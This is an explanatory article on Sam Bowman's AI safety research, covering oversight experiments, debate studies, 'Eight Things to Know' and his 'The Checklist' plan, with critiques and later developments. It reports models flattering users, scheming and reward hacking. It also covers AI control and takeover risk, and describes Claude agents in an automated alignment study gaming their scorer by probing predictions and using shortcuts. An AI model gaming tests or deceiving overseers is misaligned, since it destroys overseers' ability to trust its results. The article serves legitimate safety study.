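# Sam Bowman of Anthropic: "The Checklist" and his views on succeeding at AI safety

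## From NYU to Anthropic: oversight experiments and "Eight Things to Know", 2021 to 2023

Sam Bowman is a language model researcher who works on AI safety at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he leads a group there that works on AI alignment and welfare, with a particular focus on evaluation. He is on long-term leave from New York University (NYU), where he is an associate professor of data science, linguistics and computer science. His 2024 essay "The Checklist" laid out what Anthropic would have to do to make very powerful AI safe. Its ideas go back to work he did between 2021 and 2023, as he moved from university research on language technology to Anthropic.

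A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers, that predicts how a text will continue. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed it enormous amounts of text and adjust the numbers bit by bit so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next. A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but it makes a poor assistant because it tends to continue its instructions instead of following them. Developers therefore train it further, in a step called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare the model's answers, and developers use those judgments to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer.

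Bowman uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean developers' ability to steer an AI system's behaviour with confidence. In *Podcast episode* (2023), he told his former supervisor Chris Potts that building an AI system consists roughly of teaching it how the world works and telling it what you want, and that alignment is the second part. Potts objected that this leaves open whose wishes the system should follow, and that a system which serves one group may seriously harm another. Bowman answered that researchers usually leave that question to AI governance and work on steerability in the meantime. He was not sure he fully agreed with this division, but he thought that getting a model to stick reliably to any particular goal was hard and probably valuable.

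RLHF relies on human judgment, so when the judges cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. Scalable oversight, later central to Bowman's plan for Anthropic, covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge themselves. His later writing also depends on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published policy that ties the training and release of models to tests and safeguards. As of 2024, the RSP set numbered tiers of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which rose with the danger a model could pose.

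### From benchmarks to alignment research

Bowman came to AI safety from testing language systems. He started at Stanford as a phonologist, switched to language technology, and finished his PhD in 2016 with work on early neural networks for text. While there, he and his supervisors paid crowdworkers to write about 500,000 pairs of sentences to test whether a system could tell if the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Within a few years systems came close to human accuracy on the test, but Bowman told Potts that some of the systems with high scores did not feel all that impressive as language tools.

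By 2021 Bowman worried more about underclaiming than about hype. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software, were so wary of hype that they often described systems as weaker than they were. One of his examples was a much-cited 2017 result in which slightly altered passages fooled reading-comprehension software but not people. Later papers cited it as a fact about current systems, although the score on the harder version of the test had risen from 39 for the best 2017 system to 69 for a 2019 model. He also sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None looked at a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of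 nearly the same design, reached 96%.

Bowman gave two reasons to care. If researchers insist that a system understands nothing, a company that sees it working will stop listening to them, and will then ignore their correct warnings that it is biased. And a field that misjudges what its technology can do now cannot prepare for what comes next. Potts was not wholly persuaded, because he gets messages from people who want, for example, to screen job applicants with software trained on film reviews, and a discouraging answer prevents harm. Bowman replied that he had aimed the paper at researchers talking to one another, and that anyone can argue against such a screening tool from evidence, without exaggerating.

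In October 2022 he explained why he had founded the NYU Alignment Research Group. He thought it plausible that another decade or so of progress at the current rate could bring human-like behaviour in most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, already had useful abilities that no one had designed. He feared that a system pursuing almost any goal hard enough would find reasons to gather power and to stop people from switching it off. He also described how RLHF could fail without anyone noticing. Training current models to be truthful produces something like an attempt to tell the truth. But if a model understands its own situation well enough, the same training may teach it to say whatever its developers believe.

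Bowman saw two possible responses. The world could halt all research that might lead to powerful AI, which would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and give up the benefits. Or it could make sure that whoever builds such systems builds them responsibly, which requires alignment methods that work, developers who use them, and governments able to keep those developers in check. He preferred the second and picked alignment because its open problems looked like NLP research. He recommended jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind but conceded that some of these labs might also be doing some of the most dangerous work in the field.

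Bowman was already at Anthropic by then. He says on his university page that his research leave began in the summer of 2022 and lasts "through at least 2025", and Potts introduced him in February 2023 as being on sabbatical at Anthropic. On his current page, Bowman calls the leave long-term and says that he led the NYU group from 2022 to 2024. Some profiles put his move to Anthropic in 2024, which is two years too late.

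### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight was hard to study in 2022 because no AI system yet broadly outperformed its supervisors. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model, which they have no particular reason to trust, without consulting the experts. This puts them in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can check the results at the end.

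Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and the researchers allowed five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Ten hired participants, five for each task, answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, which they could question however they liked, and another 100 without it. The researchers used known correct answers in place of experts.

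The researchers dropped one participant from each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model, so they hardly counted as non-experts. For the remaining eight, Bowman and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
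| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person and an unreliable model together did about ten points better than the model at its best. Some participants took to asking about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat in between, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. For questions about stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the text.

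The result is weaker evidence about oversight than it looks in the table. Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People supervising a superhuman system won't have that feedback. Misplaced confidence is a more serious problem. When the pooled vote on exam questions had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted the assistant's fluent but false statements. Bowman and colleagues said that their method was not good enough for high-stakes use, and their main claim was that such experiments were now possible.

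### Does debate help?

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is more structured. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, each pointing out the flaws in the other's case, and a human judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Debate should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Bowman's NYU group tested the idea with people playing the AI systems, and at first it failed.

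Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about QuALITY stories. They gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Extracts from the story helped the crowdworkers, but adding arguments to the extracts did not help further. The writers in that study had not answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and raised the time limit to five minutes. Judges with only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% once they had seen the counter-arguments. The differences were too small to mean much,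 but they did not favour debate. In a forum comment, Bowman wrote that the group remained broadly optimistic about debate, though not on this task and not with such tight limits on time and discussion.

The group's next attempt, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, with Bowman as last author), went better. It used the QuALITY stories again, but the judge could no longer open the story and saw only the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Most of the debaters came from NYU's debating team. The debates were live, and the judge could question both sides and stop when satisfied. This time the researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about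 a third shorter.

Part of the reversal comes from that change of comparison. In 2022 judges could search the story, so the arguments were useful only if they helped more than searching did. In 2023 judges depended entirely on what the experts told them. The 84% is therefore good evidence that a second, opposing expert helps someone who has to rely on experts, but it is no evidence that debate works better than reading the source. The two experiments do not really contradict each other, though the 2023 design is more relevant to scalable oversight, where the case that matters is a judge who has to rely on experts.

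When GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 fooled judges 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate improves relative to consultancy as the debaters become more skilled. The evidence for this trend is thin, since it comes from comparing one model with a small group of people, and the team added the consultancy condition only in June 2023, about four months into data collection.

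Stronger models have since allowed a better test of the trend. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replaced the human judge with a weaker AI model and used programming and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One strong model proposed a solution, and a critic that could agree or disagree commented on it. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts in the three most capable of five model pairings, as Michael and colleagues would have predicted, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

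Elasky and colleagues traced the split to two requirements: the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that debate works because of the back-and-forth. The findings rest on only five pairings, and nobody has tested whether they carry over to work that no program can check, where people would most want the help.

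### "Eight Things to Know"

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made language models a public matter, Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, set out eight claims for lawmakers, journalists and scholars from other fields. He offered them as views that were fairly common among the people who build these models and that outsiders might find surprising:

1. Models predictably become more capable as developers invest more, even without targeted innovation.
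2. Many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a by-product of that investment.
3. Models often seem to learn and use representations of the outside world.
4. Nobody has reliable techniques for steering what models do.
5. Experts cannot yet interpret a model's inner workings.
6. Human performance on a task is no upper limit on a model's performance.
7. Models need not express the values of their makers, or those of the web text they learn from.
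8. Brief interactions with a model are often misleading.

"Eight Things to Know" opens with two related claims, that language models improve predictably as they are scaled up and that their specific abilities are unpredictable. Researchers had found scaling laws, curves that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. OpenAI used such a curve to forecast GPT-4's loss from small models that together took about a thousandth of the resources. Bowman also pointed out that the original GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 hardly differed in design, but GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computation to train as the original.

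But loss is an average, and it does not show which skills will appear. Bowman describes a lab that trains a bigger model as "buying a mystery box". On BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 tests, some scores rose smoothly as models grew, others jumped, and some stayed flat or fell. Researchers seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could pick up a task from a few examples, and they noticed only months after its release that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

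Much more data on loss became public in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A pseudonymous forum user, gw, offered a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and made two years of ordinary progress at once.

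Even if gw is wrong, the bend in the curve does not refute Bowman, because his claim tied loss to investment rather than to time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still uses loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A loss curve therefore leaves out part of what makes a finished model capable.

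In 2023, developers could steer a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it on good examples or applying reinforcement learning. Bowman wrote that none of these methods guarantees that a model will behave properly in every plausible situation, or even that it will try to. He expected larger models to understand more easily what people want from them, but also to get better at recognising the situations they were trained in, and so at behaving well in those and differently elsewhere. Researchers had already found models agreeing with users' stated opinions to flatter them, and endorsing common misconceptions more often when the user seemed less educated. Microsoft had tested its Bing chatbot extensively before the launch, but early versions still behaved in bizarre and manipulative ways in public. Anthropic's audits of 2025 and 2026 concern whether developers can now steer models reliably.

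Bowman wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily explain what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model used to produce a given output. He thought any exact account of a model's hundreds of billions of connections would be too complex for a person to follow. Several methods that had seemed to offer insight had later proved badly misleading. Researchers also couldn't just ask the model, because the reasoning it writes out may not match the process that produced its answer.

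Researchers can now often identify which concept a particular part of a network responds to. This is a real advance on 2023, but it falls well short of a full account of a model's reasoning or goals. In his November 2026 post, Pachocki still described pretraining as less interpretable than the methods developers build around it. He also proposed, as Kaplan summarises it, that labs hold their models below agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches set milestones, which would be unnecessary if understanding were keeping pace with capability.

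Bowman gave two reasons why a model trained to imitate human writing could outperform the people who wrote it. A model is trained on over 10,000 times as many words as a person sees by adolescence, so it has far more information to remember and combine. Reinforcement learning can also teach it to give answers that people can recognise as good but could not produce themselves, much as programs learned to play Go better than any human. His direct evidence was modest. Models predicted the next word of a text better than people did, and people had taught models to do a few simple tasks more accurately than their teachers could.

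The evidence is now stronger, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had long tried and failed to prove. Mathematics is relatively easy to supervise, though, because a computer can check a formal proof even when no person could have found it. Elasky and colleagues note that progress has been slower in areas such as the design of scientific experiments, where no program can determine whether an answer is good and training relies heavily on the judgment of human experts or other models.

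## "The Checklist" (2024): using AI systems to do safety research

In September 2024, Bowman published *The Checklist* on his own website. The essay describes a plan in which AI systems would do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. It received long replies on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Bowman drew heavily on discussions among Anthropic's staff, but he presented the essay as his own best guess and wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company. He expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

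Bowman started from seven assumptions, none of which he thought certain. By transformative AI (TAI) he meant AI that could replace a person in any job that people can do remotely, including AI research. He assumed that TAI is possible, that it would probably arrive this decade in a world much like today's, and that much more capable systems could follow. He thought TAI could speed up AI research enough to produce substantially superhuman systems within a few months or years. Many of these systems could pursue large real-world goals for long stretches with little supervision, and careless use of them could be extraordinarily destructive. He also assumed that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems become more powerful.

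Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote some of the longest replies to Bowman's forum post, put the chance that human-level AI is possible at 98%, but the chance that TAI arrives before 2030 at only about 35%. A later date would not upset the plan, because Bowman divided it by what Anthropic's best models can do and attached no years to it:

| Chapter | Anthropic's best models | Level of protection | Goals |
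|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet TAI | ASL-2, ASL-3 or early ASL-4 | 19 |
| 2. Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework | Starting to qualify as TAI, not dramatically superhuman in most areas | ASL-4 | 6 |
| 3. Life after TAI | Broadly superhuman | ASL-5 | 0 |

In Chapter 2, AI greatly speeds up research, but it mostly succeeds in human-like ways that people can at least loosely follow. In Chapter 3, it may act too fast for people to keep up, using strategies they struggle to understand. Bowman left that chapter empty because he thought the safety work had to succeed before it began. By then, he thought, Anthropic could probably not recover from a major error, AI systems would do any remaining safety research better than people could, and governments would be heavily involved in the big decisions.

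This makes the length of Chapter 2 very important, and Bowman warned that it might end abruptly. Greenblatt doubted that it was a distinct period. He argued that if TAI can replace human AI researchers, it should speed up AI research more than tenfold, perhaps thirtyfold, so the runaway progress that Bowman placed at the end of Chapter 2 would already have begun.

### Good enough to use

The technical argument begins with the first AI systems that can automate large parts of research. Bowman thought their alignment could be imperfect, because developers would not yet trust them with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it grew into a global catastrophe. But he wanted alignment methods that were general and cheap enough for products sold to the public. Anthropic might manage with a research assistant used only in-house under heavy expert monitoring, but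 he thought this would leave the company in a very delicate position.

Scalable oversight is the main part of this step. Bowman wanted to use it to train trustworthy agents for complex, open-ended tasks, which are much harder to judge than the multiple-choice questions in his 2022 experiment. Obstacles include reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, and the limits of human attention. He also listed scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers, but considered it less of a problem for now. Greenblatt was not convinced that this would still be true of systems as capable as top human experts. If he is right, Bowman's tolerance for imperfect alignment looks less safe, because developers are least likely to catch bad behaviour in a scheming model.

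In case alignment fell short, Bowman wanted safeguards outside the model, such as automated monitoring, that would prevent serious harm even if the model was trying to cause it.

Anthropic would then have to show that all this was enough. Bowman doubted that anyone could specify in advance which tests a near-human-level system must pass. He therefore proposed safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe under stated conditions. Because models may come to recognise tests and behave differently in them, Anthropic would need a separate case that its tests could be trusted. Bowman suggested keeping a few draft safety cases at all times and choosing research projects by how likely they were to fill a gap in one.

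Bowman hoped that some of the strongest evidence would come from interpretability, research that tries to work out what a model is computing by examining its internals. The ultimate aim was something like a proof that a model has some property, but he thought even partial successes could be among the most trustworthy parts of a safety case. But Greenblatt put the chance that interpretability would cut risk tenfold compared with simpler methods at under 10%, and the chance of a threefold cut at under 20%.

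Greenblatt preferred to rely on AI control, safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to defeat them. He hoped control could cut risk more than tenfold. He would also experiment on models deliberately made misaligned, look for the same faults in real models, and use a collection of tricks that might help but are hard to evaluate. Yet he thought even this combination would probably not bring the risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage below 0.5% throughout the ASL-4 period.

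Greenblatt's percentages are personal judgments, and Bowman did not plan to rely on interpretability alone. He called a best-case outcome for interpretability unlikely and planned for other evidence. Some would come from stress tests and automated attacks, which look for rare inputs that make a model or its monitors fail. The rest would come from basic science, for example on how risks grow with a model's size or how to delete a dangerous ability. Interpretability still falls far short, so for now a safety case has to rely on this other evidence.

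### AI systems as alignment researchers

Bowman set a much higher standard for Chapter 2. By its end, he wrote, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment for substantially superhuman systems. They could instead solve a related problem, such as corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off), as long as this rules out a catastrophic loss of control. Human-level AI systems would do much of the work, while people kept enough of an overview to judge the results. Because these systems would be imperfectly aligned, the plan works only if people can tell whether the solution is right.

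Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the three chapters to the business plan of the Underpants Gnomes in the cartoon *South Park*, which goes from collecting underpants to profit with only a question mark in between. He agreed that carrying out Bowman's list would leave the world far better off, but complained that Bowman said what to achieve without saying how, or why the items would be enough. Greenblatt had a similar worry, because Bowman had named no concrete research bets for solving alignment perfectly, and Greenblatt thought few plausible ones existed and all were likely to fail.

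One commenter found the gnome joke unserious because early versions of the missing step already existed, such as Sakana AI's AI Scientist and an AI agent for interpretability research. Another replied that such demonstrations would not persuade most sceptics, who doubted that the approach would still work for a superintelligence. That reply seems right about the 2024 demonstrations, which showed that models could carry out steps of research but provided little evidence about how people would recognise a good solution to alignment.

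Anthropic has since tested the idea directly. The study in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gave Claude a problem that stands in for people supervising a superhuman system. A weak model acts as teacher and labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

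For instance, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and three colleagues, gives the technical details. Bowman is not an author. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task in which the model predicts which of two chat answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours. Each had its own workspace and a vague research direction, and they shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. They designed their own experiments, sent predictions to a separate server for scoring, and reached a score of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

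The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so in effect they tuned their methods on the same test used to grade them. Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The team also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong, partly from the stronger model's opinions, corrects those labels, retrains the student and repeats. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. The stronger model's opinions, as the researchers had extracted them, were too weak a signal to correct the labels. Since the researchers tried only one method and a simple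 way of reading those opinions, the failure is only weak evidence about whether other methods would transfer.

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem, because that answer was usually correct. Others ran the code they were supposed to assess, or changed single predictions and used the change in score to work out the right labels. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing tests that agents cannot game. Using teams of agents may make such tests harder to design, because Anthropic has found in other work that teams produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

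In August 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run.

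In another part of the follow-up, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, which is closer to Bowman's Chapter 2. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work across the ten failures. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of them, because the current model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

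These are real results in automated safety research, but in both studies the agents worked towards a score a computer could calculate. Benchmarks cover failures people have already thought to test for, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training. No comparable score exists for the "perfect" solution Bowman wanted before Chapter 3. Anthropic suggests that if agents find better weak-to-strong methods, those methods could be used to train agents to judge vaguer research. That would begin to answer Mowshowitz's question about how, but it remains a proposal.

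### An exit plan

Greenblatt also objected to where the plan ends. He thought Bowman seemed to want to solve alignment and then hand everything to governments, which might build wildly superhuman AI as fast as they could. Greenblatt asked for an explicit exit plan, with an argument that the final state would be acceptable. He also wanted a delay, perhaps of at least five years, between full TAI and wildly superhuman AI.

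In Greenblatt's own plan, developers first use AI systems to speed up research while keeping them under strict control. Once the systems match top human experts, developers rule out serious hidden misalignment and then trust the systems enough to defer to them, even on questions where people cannot check the answer. These systems should preferably be no smarter than the best people. The systems would then have more than three years to work out what to do next, and might recommend waiting longer. Meanwhile, AI labour would help to gain time by demonstrating dangers and by improving ways to monitor data centres and verify agreements between countries. Greenblatt thought a large share of the risk came from building systems much smarter than people, whose actions nobody can follow.

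A reader asked Greenblatt how he would align even these human-level systems. He answered that the main plan was to do huge amounts of research with AI. He admitted that this was a weak point, but said most realistic proposals had one at least as serious. When asked how anyone could trust an AI's judgment on matters that people cannot check, he suggested testing it on hard problems in fields where they can, such as string theory.

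The forum user RobertM asked what would stop a second, less careful developer from going ahead during the delay. If nothing would, a careful developer might conclude that it had to build superhuman AI first. RobertM did not endorse that conclusion but doubted that the US government could enforce a worldwide halt. Greenblatt thought it could, with help from human-level AI. He put the risk from such systems at around 25% even if developers made only a token effort at safety, and expected that serious effort could bring it much lower. He thought a private company would have to commit massive crimes to try to impose its own solution on the world without government support.

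Greenblatt's plan requires less from alignment research than Bowman's does, because nobody has to align a superhuman system right away, but it requires far more from governments. Support for slowing down has since reached the top of the industry. In September 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A voluntary slowdown would not address RobertM's concern, because he worried about a developer that would not join.

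### Who does the steering?

Even complete success at alignment in Bowman's narrow sense would only give developers systems they can steer. Wei Dai, another commenter on the forum post, asked why anyone should expect developers to steer them well. Power or persuasion might corrupt the developers, or the governments able to coerce them, and they might not be benevolent to begin with. Even well-intentioned people could make philosophical mistakes in a situation this new. Dai saw no plan for gaining the wisdom the situation would require and said the essay had made him more worried. Potts had raised part of this objection with Bowman in 2023.

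Bowman's answer, at the end of the essay, is that if Anthropic is still in a position to make major decisions in Chapter 3, its main objective should be to help place those decisions with institutions or processes, some of which might not exist yet, that have "the democratic legitimacy, and the wisdom, to make them well". Dai had read this passage and thought Bowman was passing the problem on to others without asking whether they could handle it.

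The essay covers slightly more than Dai acknowledged. The last goal of Chapter 2 is to offer AI tools that help people make high-stakes decisions, for example through better forecasting, education or consensus-building. But Bowman gave this only one paragraph and treated it largely as product design. Better tools would not restrain a government or company that wanted to misuse its power, so this part of Dai's objection is still valid.

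### How near is Chapter 2?

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's shift from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once.

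OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated that agents working without help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The percentages are rough because people's working times are estimates and, for its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded.

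Evidence from outside the company is mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. By contrast, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the best agents still struggle with research that lacks a well-defined task. Its authors call that finding tentative, partly because their sample was small, and disclose that they were already known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI.

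By Bowman's definition of TAI, Chapter 2 has not begun, because AI systems fail most half-day research tasks when left alone and so cannot replace a researcher. But he expected the chapter to begin gradually and somewhat ambiguously, and part of his description already fits, since AI significantly speeds up research. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. At that pace, Chapter 1, to which Bowman assigned most of the safety work, may be nearly over.

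## The Checklist's demands on the company, and what became of them by 2026

Many of the goals in "The Checklist" concern how Anthropic runs itself, and most of those are in Chapter 1. Bowman wanted the company to stay near the front of the field, bind itself to good rules, protect its models from theft, accept outside judgement, be ready to stop, and prepare for the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own. The company, not Bowman, is responsible for its later decisions.

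### Staying near the frontier

Bowman's list opens with "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities". He wrote that Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, the most capable AI of the day. In his view, if the company ran short of computing power, botched a big training run or missed a change in methods, it would lose most of its chance to contribute. He called staying close to the frontier, within the limits set by the RSP, "perhaps our top priority in Chapter 1".

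The forum user aysja replied that Bowman never showed why safety work has to be done at the frontier. Aysja thought researchers could surely develop automated attacks on models, control techniques and safety cases while slightly behind it, and understood that Anthropic had originally planned to stay behind other labs. Because advancing AI might end the world, aysja considered staying at the frontier the most important strategic choice in the plan and wanted far more argument for it.

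Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a fuller defence, based mostly on influence, whereas Bowman's was about access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt its safety methods and match its practices to attract staff. He supports this with his own experience of recruiting. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

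Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closer to an answer on access. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or autonomous action, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This supports Bowman's claim that safety researchers need capable models to study, but it does not show that Anthropic has to be among the first to build the next such model, which is what aysja had questioned.

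That essay, published in September 2026, mainly called for slower progress. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators a permanent place inside it, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to giving evaluators that place. In November Amodei still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Bowman had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of AI companies. The list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) copied on 28 July includes him among 533 people from Anthropic.

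Critics see a gap between these words and the company's conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, an in-house chip team, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the deals and the spending were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and agreed the company could have handled the comment better. Most of the slowing he proposes still depends on other companies and governments, while Anthropic stays near the frontier by its own efforts.

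### Rules that would survive a sceptic

As Bowman described the RSP in 2024, Anthropic tested how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, and would pause if it could not show that its safeguards dealt with the danger. Bowman also wanted the policy to prove to the industry that a company could be both competitive and safe. He thought the rules could go wrong in four ways. Anthropic would run unacceptable risks if they were too lax, and would lose money and credibility in a needless pause if they were too strict. Vague rules would earn little trust and give other companies little to copy. Rules that were too detailed too early would commit staff to pointless work.

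Bowman proposed the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe. Suppose another developer adopts the RSP as binding policy and puts someone who thinks such fears are mostly nonsense in charge of it. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see, so that it can be held responsible. He compared this to cybersecurity standards, which give a company some protection even if its managers never expect an attack.

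aysja argued that the RSP of the time failed the test. If a model crossed a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training, but it then had to analyse whether the evaluation had been "overly conservative". The company could therefore decide after the fact that a red line had not been one. aysja expected the evidence to be ambiguous nearly always, and a long pause could kill the company, so only unequivocal proof of danger would stop it. The tests themselves also depended on goodwill. Nick Joseph of Anthropic had said that a good result required researchers who were really trying to bring out a model's abilities, and a sceptic's staff might not try very hard.

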